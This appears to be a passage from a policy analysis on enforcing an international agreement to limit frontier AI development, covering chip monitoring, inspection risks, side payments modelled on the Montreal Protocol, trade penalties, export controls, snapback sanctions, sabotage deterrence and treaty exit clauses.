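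An agreement would arguably be more stable if such devices only monitored chips and did not restrict their use. A country whose chips are only monitored can restart development as soon as it learns that a partner has cheated, and this threat deters the partner. If the rules are built into everyone's chips, the injured country may first have to get its own chips unlocked, which may require the consent of the country that cheated. In Gan's example, each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months.

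Built-in limits could also make governments distrust the chips. A country that feared its rival had hidden a way to disable them might secretly make chips without the device. This fear has some basis. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could design the device together, or that each could supply its own processor and the chip would work only with approval from both.

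One weakness of the argument is that a built-in limit can slow the violator too, since it must break the locks or find other chips before it can start training. If the violator needed four months to do this and its partners needed two months to unlock their own chips, the limit would add two months to the response window. Designers could also make every member's chips unlock once inspectors confirmed a breach, though a false alarm would then unlock everyone's chips.

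Monitoring also works only if governments act on what they learn. They may argue over the evidence, or decide they need the violator's help on something else. A limit built into the chip doesn't depend on governments deciding to act each time someone tries to break it.

Both approaches fail if a country can tamper with the devices, because a compromised device can report falsely or allow forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random one in every thousand. That would give a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device if a state had tampered with 1,000 of them, but only about 10 per cent if it had tampered with 100. No government has used such chips to enforce a treaty, so the case for either approach remains theoretical.

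### When transparency is itself a danger

Inspectors who learn enough to confirm that a country is complying may also learn how to attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A state has to show its partners enough to convince them without becoming vulnerable, and sometimes no amount of inspection does both.

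After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons. In 1999, press reports said that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi forces, and American officials partly confirmed them. A few weeks before the first of these reports, the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq after Iraq obstructed the inspectors. A government that remembers this has reason to keep foreign inspectors out even if it has no banned weapons.

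An AI agreement could create the same fear. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China, including every member's register of chips. Scher and colleagues also want chips kept in fewer places, partly because the chips would then be easier to disable if a member broke the rules. A third country that joined would in effect give both powers a list of targets.

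Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so the model omits this danger, but it can be added. Suppose each country loses 0.3 in security by accepting inspectors, however many inspections there are. Each would then devote fewer resources to monitoring, and cooperation could last only until about month 12 instead of month 18.9. If the loss were greater than 0.64, the countries would not sign.

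Inspectors can sometimes confirm compliance without seeing much. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of a former missile plant for 13 years. They weighed and sometimes x-rayed the vehicles that came out, but did not enter the plant. Compliance is harder to check from the gates of a data centre, because the results of its computation leave through a cable.

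Harack and colleagues propose that simple devices inside each data centre record what the chips do. A separate data centre, which both sides had examined, would check those records without revealing the code or data to either government. This would protect secrets much better than letting foreign inspectors read the code, but it would not hide where the chips are, and both governments would have to trust the shared data centre.

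Limits on the connections between chips need no access to code and would be ready sooner. Scher and colleagues would also allow more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Other members might reasonably suspect that a government would put a forbidden project at one of these sites.

Satellites can already see the largest data centres, so the register would reveal less about them than it first appears. But Coe and Vaynman find the same obstacle in the Cold War, even though each superpower could already destroy the other with nuclear weapons. The United States and China are in that position today, so the obstacle is likely to affect an AI agreement too, especially while the technology that might reduce it is still in development.

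### Deals that need no detecting

Better inspection shortens the time a member can cheat unnoticed, but a member that leaves openly has nothing to conceal. In December 2002 North Korea disabled the cameras at its Yongbyon reactor site and expelled the international inspectors. The next month it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in October 2006 it tested its first nuclear weapon. Other governments had known what it was doing almost from the first day and had nearly four years to respond, but they did not stop it.

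If a member openly left an AI agreement, its partners could still use the inspection records to tell how many chips it had and estimate how soon it might overtake them. They would then have to decide what to do, and the member would have considered their likely response before leaving.

Some separate deals would involve no violation for inspectors to find. If the United States and China used their control of the Council to raise the training limit for themselves, every chip would still be in its place and every training run would have approval. Their allies would receive an accurate report that all members were complying.

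## Payments that keep members in

Inspectors cannot stop a member from leaving openly, but its partners can make staying worth more. In Gan's game of an AI pause, a member that trusts its partner to hold back gains 0.7 by advancing alone, and deterring it requires a 32 per cent chance of timely detection. A side payment of 0.35 for complying halves the gain, which lowers the required chance of detection to 16 per cent. A payment of 0.7 removes the gain, so the member would comply even if nobody was watching.

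If partners keep paying a cheating member until they catch it, a payment of 0.35 lowers the required chance of detection only to 27 per cent, and doubling the payment to 0.7 lowers it only to 24 per cent. Payments work better if the member has to hand something over to get them, as when a government sells its spare chips to the coalition, because it can't keep both the chips and the money.

The game does not give a dollar figure for such a payment, but 0.35 is a little under half of what Gan assumes it costs to develop frontier AI and more than a third of the value the game assigns to a country's survival. A payment's effect depends on its size relative to what the member could gain by leaving, so payments are most promising for states with little chance of winning a race.

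### Who can afford to pay

If one member pays another, the payer has less reason to stay. Suppose two identical countries agree that A will pay B 0.35 for complying. The payment lowers the chance of detection needed to deter B to 16 per cent. But it leaves A with only 2.15 from the pause and raises the chance needed to deter A to 48 per cent, which makes the pause harder to protect than it was without the payment.

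The result changes if A is more worried than B. Suppose A thinks the risks are so high that it faces a trust dilemma, getting 2.5 from joint restraint and 2.2 from advancing alone. A can then pay B up to 0.3 and still have no reason to cheat. With a payment of 0.3, an 18 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter B, down from 32 per cent.

Economists who study pollution treaties have found much the same. Dong (2012) surveys the literature in *Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries* and concludes that payments do little among similar countries but often help when countries differ. In the model from *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, payments add little if countries differ only in the cost of cutting pollution, but they increase cooperation more as countries differ more in the harm they expect from pollution. For AI, the governments that most fear harm would then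 be the natural payers.

In the ten-state example with a cost of 3.5, suppose the four members of the stable coalition make the commitment that Carraro and Siniscalco call for, binding themselves to stay whatever happens. They could then profitably pay each of the other six states the 2.5 it needs to join, and the total gain would rise from 26 to 65.

The four payers would get only 2.75 each, while the six paid states would get 9 each. A payer that stopped restraining itself and stopped paying would also get 9, because the other three would still find it worthwhile to continue. Only a real commitment prevents payers from leaving. The prospect of payments can also stop the coalition from forming, because every state would rather wait for an offer than be one of the four payers.

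Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, note that countries need less commitment when they differ. Barrett (2001) argues that strong differences can themselves act as a commitment. A country that gains enough from an agreement will stay in it without being bound, so the others can rely on its money.

Carraro and Siniscalco also consider offering members a club good, which they can share and keep from outsiders, such as the results of joint research. This could reward every member without anyone giving up money. But part of the benefit may be an advantage over competitors outside the agreement, which shrinks as more countries join, so members may prefer to keep some countries out. An AI agreement that needs every capable state to join would not work if members excluded any of them.

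### The Montreal Protocol

The best-documented success is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its members agreed to cut their use of CFCs and halons, chemicals found in refrigerators, foams and fire extinguishers. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, the treaty began with 46 countries, including all the major producers, and every state had joined by 2009. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

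The United States had good reason to pay other countries to join the Montreal Protocol. Its officials had calculated that cutting CFCs, even if no other country did, would benefit Americans far more than it cost them, mainly by preventing skin cancer. But China and India did not join at first, and new factories there could have undone much of the improvement.

Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, describe how China decided whether to join the Montreal Protocol. Its planning commission feared that the treaty would slow economic growth. The ministry in charge of refrigerator factories wanted to join because members would not buy refrigerators containing CFCs from non-members. The ministries eventually agreed that China would sign only once the treaty guaranteed money and technology. China could insist on this because it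 made and used more of these chemicals than any other developing country.

In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol met in London and created the Multilateral Fund. Donors promised $160 million for its first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China ratified the amended treaty in June 1991, and India followed a year later. Developing countries with low consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals also had ten more years to meet the treaty's deadlines.

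The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of making the same product without the banned chemical. *Opportunities and Challenges for the 20th Anniversary of the Montreal Protocol* (Norman, DeCanio and Fan, 2007) reports that the Fund had supported thousands of projects and that the cost of eliminating each unit of the chemicals had fallen over time. Engineers can estimate the cost of converting a factory, but nobody could produce a similar estimate for giving up the chance to lead in AI.

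At first the Fund paid China project by project, so one factory could convert at the Fund's expense while another expanded. In 1996 China exceeded its voluntary targets by 94 per cent for production and 65 per cent for consumption. The Fund then began paying for whole industries, a year at a time, provided China met that year's reduction. China met its first binding limit, a freeze on CFCs, in 1999. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* calls the new method far more effective because it closed major loopholes. Zhao and Ortolano also credit local inspectors, whom the government had left out until 1997, so the payments were only part of the reason China complied.

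Some Chinese companies later cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had been rising for about five years, although production had officially ended in 2010. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government raided factories, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists could detect the gas in the air thousands of kilometres away, but an illegal training run leaves no such trace.

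### Money or trade

Trade restrictions backed up the payments. Members could not trade CFCs or halons with countries outside the treaty, or import products containing them from those countries, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The treaty also included plans for a ban on goods made with the chemicals, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but members decided that it was impractical. A country outside the treaty could avoid the restrictions by showing that it kept to the same limits. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the restrictions were meant to stop producers from moving to countries that had not signed.

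People disagree about whether the money or the trade restrictions did more to bring countries in. Zhao and Ortolano call the Fund the dominant incentive for China, and the timing supports them, since the trade rules were in the treaty from 1987 but China joined only after the Fund existed. Yet one of China's ministries first wanted to join because the country might lose refrigerator exports.

Taiwan is better evidence for the trade restrictions. It could neither join the treaty nor receive money from the Fund, but it followed the treaty's schedule, largely to protect its exports. South Korea, another big exporter, joined in 1992 and has not drawn on the Fund. So the money was probably what mattered most for China and India, while the trade restrictions probably mattered most for smaller economies that depended on exports. The two also reinforced each other, because each country that joined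 for the money left fewer markets for those still outside.

The Fund now faces a shortage. Since 2016 the treaty has also covered HFCs, which replaced CFCs and warm the climate, and developing countries need help to reduce them. KT Press puts the Fund's budget for 2024–26 at a record $965 million. For 2027–29, the treaty's expert panel estimated a need of between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that members approved $695 million in November 2026, including $335 million left over from earlier years. That is between 41 and 57 per cent of the estimated need. If recipients now reduce HFCs more slowly, that will suggest their compliance depended heavily on the money.

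### What an AI agreement could pay with

An AI agreement could offer its members several things besides cash.

| Payment | Could partners withdraw it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI models | Yes, if the models stay on their servers | The recipient depends on the supplier |
| Compute | Only if the chips stay in their data centres | The recipient could use it for forbidden training |
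| Shared safety research | No, once the recipient has it | It may also help build stronger AI |
| A share of AI revenue | Yes, before each payment | Nobody knows how large it will be |
| Security guarantees | Yes, but this may hurt the guarantor too | The recipient may doubt the promise |

Scher and colleagues would encourage states to join the American and Chinese coalition by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If that failed, the coalition could impose sanctions. Kokotajlo's proposal also relies on sharing the benefits.

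Belfield (2024) makes the most detailed proposal for rewarding members with chips, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would share the benefits of AI and monitor how countries regulate it, and only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while the nuclear goods that governments control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. A coalition that included the countries where those companies operate could therefore withhold chips more easily than nuclear suppliers can withhold equipment.

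Belfield's plan would regulate frontier training rather than stop it. Chips would be a smaller reward under a strict cap, because their owners could only run existing models and train small ones with them.

Shared safety research is a weak incentive to stay. If a member left and started racing, its former partners would want it to have the best safety methods available, so a threat to withhold them would be hard to believe.

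AI companies could also commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, as researchers in Oxford proposed in 2020 with the windfall clause. A coalition could direct that money to members that complied, though the clause was not designed for this.

The American AI export programme and Pax Silica offer similar goods, but as a reward for countries that align with the United States. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. This resembles a payment tied to monitoring, but the conditions are mainly meant to keep the chips from China and do not limit what the two companies can train.

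### Taking the payment and leaving

A member could collect its payment and then leave. Money it has already received does not affect its next decision, so partners do better to pay in instalments and stop if they discover a breach. Suppose they promise five instalments of 0.35. At the start the member has 1.75 to lose, and an 18 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. The chance needed rises to 27 per cent when only one instalment remains, and returns to 32 per cent after the last. Saving a large part of the money for the end would help keep the chance needed lower in the later stages.

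Ukraine's nuclear disarmament shows that staged exchanges can work. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send Russia at least 200 of the warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union within ten months, while Russia supplied fuel for Ukrainian power stations over the same period. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia, the United States and Britain also assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders, but Russia broke its assurance in 2014, when Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold.

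A deal with North Korea had a more mixed result, because the instalments secured only the restraint that inspectors could check. From 1994 the United States and its partners promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two nuclear reactors, and North Korea stopped producing plutonium at Yongbyon. Inspectors could check that freeze, which lasted eight years, but during that time North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The oil shipments stopped in November 2002 after the United States accused it of secret enrichment work, and North Korea expelled the inspectors the next month.

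Instalments also require the recipient to trust the payers. Zhao and Ortolano report that by December 1994 the Multilateral Fund was nearly $10 million short for projects that qualified. Some experts thought donors had slowed their payments once developing countries had ratified. Britain ended its subsidy to Prussia in 1794, and Prussia left the war against France within months. The payers could reassure a member by depositing the money in advance with a neutral body, which would release an instalment after each successful inspection.

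*Financial Transfers* (2019) models the timing of payments for climate cooperation. If the payers cannot bind themselves in advance, they can achieve the widest cooperation by paying after a country invests in cleaner technology but before anyone measures its emissions. Paying only for results costs less in the cases where it works. In an AI agreement, partners might pay part of the sum when a member moves its chips into monitored facilities and the rest in installments after each year of verified compliance.

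### Threatening to leave for more money

Once members know that their partners will pay them to remain, they have a reason to seem less willing to stay. Chinese ministries had an incentive to overstate their industries' use of ozone-depleting chemicals, because that could bring in more money from the Fund.

A scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, did worse. It gave chemical companies credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some plants produced more of it when they could earn credits. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

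Partners can limit this by setting a formula and a cut-off date in advance. The Multilateral Fund refused to pay for converting factories built after July 1995, so nobody could profit by building a factory just to be paid to convert it. An AI agreement could likewise base payments on the chips each country had before negotiations began. Otherwise, governments might stockpile chips to get larger payments.

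A formula also makes it easier to refuse a member that demands more, since any increase would have to go to everyone. But it prevents partners from making a special offer to a member that really has a better one from outside.

### When an outsider can pay more

With no penalty, a payment of 0.35 raises the open offer needed to make a member leave from 1.5 to 1.85. But the partners may not know which member the outsider will approach. If they pay ten members 0.35 each, they spend 3.5 to raise the offer needed for any one of them by 0.35. The outsider can concentrate on one member, whose departure may make the others cheaper to win over.

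Partners therefore do better to offer something that the outsider cannot supply. In 1978 the Arab governments could offer Egypt only money, while Israel could return Sinai. If the United States and China both belonged to an AI agreement, hardly any outsider could match the chips and models they could give other members. But if the United States wanted to break up a coalition of middle powers, it could offer members chips and models that the coalition could not match. The Montreal Protocol is no guide to competing with an outsider's offer, because no rival government tried to pay China to keep making CFCs.

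### Paying with something dangerous

Paying a member in chips or models can help it do what the agreement forbids. Suppose partners give a member chips worth 0.35, but those chips raise its payoff from advancing alone by 0.5. Deterring the member then requires a 31 per cent chance of detection, almost as high as with no payment.

Civilian nuclear aid can help the recipient build weapons. Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use, but India used the reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats, though most recipients never started one.

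For AI, partners could keep the chips in their own monitored data centres and let members use approved models remotely. They could also share what the models produce, such as new medicines, without sharing the models. No treaty has tried this, so there is no direct evidence that it would keep members in. A member would probably value remote access less than its own chips, because its partners could cut off that access, so they would have to offer more.

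## Penalties, supply denial and exit rules

In Gan's game of an AI pause, a penalty of 1 lowers the chance of detection needed to deter a breach from 32 to 22 per cent. It also raises the largest open offer the coalition can withstand from 1.5 to 2.5. Both results assume that the partners impose the penalty and resume their own development. If they impose the penalty but keep holding back, an offer above 0.3 will make a member leave.

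The member also has to believe that its partners will impose the penalty. If it thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that they will, a penalty of 1 deters no better than a certain penalty of 0.3. Partners have reason to hesitate, because most penalties also hurt the states that impose them.

### Trade penalties

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a penalty that benefits the countries that impose it. Club members charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A large importer can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep selling there.

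Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a 15-region model of the world economy. Without a tariff, no region joined the coalition. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of 3 per cent achieved all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a tariff of 5 per cent achieved nearly all of them. At $100, most regions chose to pay the tariff rather than join unless it was close to 10 per cent, and some stayed out even then. When Nordhaus started the model with the Kyoto Protocol's original members and no tariff, cooperation collapsed in every simulation.

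In one example, the United States is deciding whether to join the other high-income countries at a price of $25. Without a tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion by joining. It would avoid $15.6 billion in losses from the members' tariffs and gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on countries still outside.

That last gain disappears once every country has joined. Nordhaus estimates that if all the other regions were members and the tariff was 2 per cent, staying out would cost the United States about $10 billion a year in trade, only slightly more than the $8.2 billion it would save. An outside offer of $2 billion a year could therefore tempt it to leave. The model excludes side payments between countries, including offers like this.

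Nordhaus also assumes that non-members do not retaliate, and would change international trade law to forbid retaliation. In *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions*, Hagen and Schneider (2022) argue that threatening trade measures can help keep members in a global club, but that a small club's sanctions can backfire if outsiders retaliate. In an earlier study, they concluded that sanctions would not work unless both Europe and the United States were in the club.

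In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) found that every country would join the club even if non-members could retaliate with tariffs. But the club could sustain only a lower carbon price if it had fewer founders. The price could be $53 a ton if the European Union and the United States founded the club, and $89 if China was also a founder. With all three as founders, the club would achieve 68 per cent of the best possible cut in emissions. In Bourany's (2024) model, the best club leaves out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran even with a 50 per cent tariff.

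A climate club can work without a few oil producers, but an AI agreement may fail if one capable state stays out. Members would also give up a great deal by halting frontier training, so a halt resembles the $100 carbon price more than the $25 one. A tariff high enough to matter to a leading power would probably provoke retaliation. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent. China raised its own to 125 per cent and restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers needed. Both governments backed down within about five weeks.

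### Denying supplies

From the start of the Cold War until 1994, the United States and its allies kept military technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods without a treaty, and each enforced the lists through its own laws. Any member could block an exception.

The best-known breach was secret. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, shipped machine tools to a Leningrad shipyard that could use them to make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms company, supplied the computer controls. The export papers misdescribed the goods. An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, but the Japanese government believed Toshiba Machine's denials until American officials produced more evidence.

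Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and the heads of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned. In 1988 the US Congress imposed a three-year ban on imports from the companies directly responsible and barred the US government from buying from their parent companies. These penalties fell on companies rather than on Japan or Norway, whose help the United States needed against the Soviet Union. Japan and Norway both tightened their export controls.

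American penalties worked less well when allied governments openly disagreed. In June 1982 President Reagan extended sanctions to European companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany backed their companies, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

The present controls on chip-making machines are looser than CoCom's. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Dutch and Japanese companies also made essential machines, so the United States needed their governments to restrict sales too. They agreed in January 2023, but nobody published the terms. Japan's rules took effect that July and the first Dutch ones in September. Chinese factories bought many machines, mostly older ones that the rules still allowed. China's share of the machine sales of ASML, the main Dutch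 supplier, rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to nearly half in the first half of 2024.

The United States also claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology. When it extended this claim to more chip-making machines in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had their own export controls. The exemption in effect rewards the two countries for cooperating, and the United States can withdraw it.

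In November 2025 the United States and China agreed to suspend some of their newest export controls for a year. The next month President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. The United States, which leads the chip controls, had made its own deals with the country they target. This made it harder to ask Dutch and Japanese companies to keep giving up sales, though it broke no published promise to either country. The controls depend heavily on what the American government wants from China at the time.

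Supply denial has a more basic weakness as a penalty for leaving an AI agreement, because it stops a state from getting new chips but leaves it with the working chips it already has. In Gan's example, a violator needs 12 months or less to catch up, and an embargo may hardly affect it in that time. Denial is more useful before a breach, because a state that has never had many chips has fewer to use if it leaves. Denial also gives the target a reason to make its own chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chip-printing machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

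### Penalties that return by default

Most coalitions have to agree before they punish anyone, so a single member with a veto can protect a violator. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran instead made punishment the default. The United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions in Resolution 2231, but any state in the deal could complain that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, a procedure diplomats called snapback. Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions, because any other permanent member could veto the resolution needed to prevent it.

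On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran because it had enriched uranium far beyond the 2015 nuclear deal's limits. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September only four of the UN Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

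Russia and China declared the snapback procedure legally void and said they would not apply the sanctions. In October they joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired. The European Union restored its own sanctions, but China was by far the largest buyer of Iranian oil. Snapback had removed the veto over reimposing sanctions, but Russia and China could still refuse to apply them.

The AI agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues has no snapback. A party that suspects another can demand an explanation within five days and then go to the Executive Council. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

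Under a snapback rule, penalties would start 30 days after a complaint by either power unless both agreed to stop them. A violator could no longer block penalties, but each power could also punish the other, or the other's allies, on a false charge. This was less of a problem in the Iran deal because only Iran could be punished.

### Pooled command and pooled compute

Members can also make leaving harder by putting what they would take with them under joint control. Until the spring of 1918, Britain and France each commanded their own armies on the western front. After the German attack in March, they gave General Ferdinand Foch authority to coordinate both armies, and he soon received strategic direction of the American forces too. Each national commander could still appeal to his own government if he thought an order endangered his army.

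Morey (2018), in *Successful Military Coalitions*, compared types of command using 188 warring sides since 1816.

| Command | Estimated chance of victory |
|---|---|
| No coalition | 21% |
| Separate national commands with a joint plan | 33% |
| Several commanders deciding together | 49% |
| One commander for all forces | 63% |

The differences between neighbouring rows are not statistically significant, though coalitions with either kind of shared command did significantly better than those fighting without a coalition. Morey also classified each coalition by the most integrated command it had, which may exaggerate the benefit because coalitions that survive longer have more time to integrate. Mahoney (2023), in *How Friends Fight*, warns that a unified command may make an army more effective without creating the political conditions for success.

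These estimates measure victory, not whether members stayed in the coalition. They are only indirectly relevant to separate peace, through Weisiger's finding that countries fighting apart from their partners were more likely to leave. Unified command tends to bring armies together, and an army scattered among its allies is hard to withdraw. But partners who already trust each other are also more willing to share command, so unified command itself may explain little of why they stay.

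Morey's data include the 1859 war in which France and Piedmont fought Austria under a unified command led by Napoleon III of France. In July he met the Austrian emperor at Villafranca and agreed terms without Piedmont, which had hoped to win Venice as well as Lombardy. The joint command tied Piedmont's army to France but did nothing to stop its own commander from making a separate peace.

For AI, Scher and colleagues describe three ways to pool control of compute, though their draft does not adopt any of them:

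- American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters that shut them down permanently.
- New chips could require regular approval from several governments, so that a state's chips would stop working if it left and the others withheld approval.
- Members could place their main data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy the equipment of a member that left.

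With such controls, partners could respond to an open departure within hours, without having to win a vote on sanctions or catch up in a race. The shutdown switch is dangerous because a government planning to leave would want to disable its partner's chips first. Renewable approval is safer, since a partner that withholds it can restore it later. But a member could use its approval to extract concessions in an unrelated dispute, as Turkey did with Sweden's entry into NATO. Putting data centres in third countries would make the hosts powerful, and a rival could try to win over a host instead of a member.

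### Force and sabotage

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets a party take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes, if there is credible evidence that any state is building superintelligence or is about to start. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions. It may not seize territory or change a government, and it must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

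No party needs the Council's permission to attack, so a veto can't block an attack as it could other penalties. The Council reviews the attack only afterwards, and if the United States or China attacked a third country on weak evidence, it could block the finding against itself. Scher and colleagues prefer to state the threat openly because a government that knows the consequences is less likely to test them.

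Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such threats could restrain states even without a treaty. A state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Since each side could do this to the other, neither could expect to win a race. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and compare it to nuclear deterrence. They want governments to clarify the steps of escalation and build data centres far from cities.

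Unlike a trade penalty, sabotage takes away what the violator hoped to gain, so it could deter a state that would be willing to pay a tariff. But the threat works only if the saboteur acts in time and the damage lasts. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt both. Nuclear deterrence concerns an attack that everyone would notice, whereas AI improves gradually and nobody has agreed which step should trigger a response. Jason Ross Arnold similarly objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government might miss a rival's breakthrough, or attack because it wrongly thought it had seen one.

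A treaty could reduce these problems by setting a training limit and giving inspectors access. But using force can end the inspections it depends on. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, an attack that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. Within two weeks Iran suspended cooperation with the international inspectors, who could no longer account for its most highly enriched uranium. An attack on data centres might likewise leave a coalition knowing less about the surviving chips than before.

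### When a leading power leaves

These penalties are all weaker against the strongest members. The United States left the Iran deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Britain, France and Germany objected but imposed no penalty. They set up a payment channel to protect trade with Iran from American sanctions, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023. Large European companies had already left Iran because they needed the American market more. Snapback could not be used against the United States because it restored sanctions only on Iran.

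Under an AI agreement, probably only China could seriously penalize the United States for leaving, and only the United States could seriously penalize China. Each could do so by resuming its own development, which in Gan's game reduces the leaver's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. Resuming development would also end the agreement for everyone else.

Smaller members have one strong source of leverage, which is that Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies make things neither power can quickly replace. Together, their governments could threaten to stop supplying whichever power left first. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defence, and ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts. These governments could therefore join the United States in cutting off China far more easily than they could cut off the United States. If both powers left together,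 the smaller states could at best slow them down.

### Notice periods and exit

Most arms control treaties let members leave, usually after a period of notice. Partners can use this time to respond, perhaps with a better offer.

| Treaty | Notice | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea, 2003 |
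| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | United States, 2001–02 |
| Ottawa treaty on landmines, 1997 | Six months | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, 2025–26 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year | United States, twice |

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a departing state to explain its reasons to the Security Council. North Korea first gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it claimed that only that one day of notice remained. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, after North Korea had tested missiles and then a nuclear weapon. The clause gave the Council a reason to act early, but its members could not agree to.

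The draft by Scher and colleagues gives states almost no right to leave. Even after a state had given 12 months' notice and surrendered its large chip clusters, its former partners could attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that wanted to race would gain nothing from leaving lawfully, so it would either stay or break the rules.

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, so that members can respond if a non-member acquires enough chips to compete. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause, partly because of the disputes over North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the American exit from the missile treaty.

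Gan's example supports the shorter notice period. The follower in that example needs about 12 months to catch up, so an outsider could catch up with a member bound by 12 months' notice before that member was free to respond. The remaining members would lose little from a shorter period, because they need only enough time to restart their own programmes, which Gan puts at no more than two months. The rest of a 12-month period would mainly give inspectors time to remove the chips.

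An exit clause can persuade a cautious government to join an agreement. Suppose a government would gain 1.5 from joining if no outsider races ahead, but would lose 8 if one does and it cannot leave. If it sees a 20 per cent chance of an outsider racing ahead, joining without an exit clause is worth 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 8, or −0.4, so it refuses. If an exit clause reduces the possible loss to 1, joining is worth 1.0.

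The same clause makes it easier for a member to accept a rival's offer, because the member can leave without being called a treaty-breaker. It can also help members leave together. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty in March 2025, and Finland followed two weeks later. They feared Russia, which had never joined, so their reason was close to the one Finke's clause is meant for. The treaty is designed to prevent exit when the temptation is greatest, so a state at war cannot leave until the war is over. Ukraine, which was at war, instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, though the treaty does not provide for suspension.

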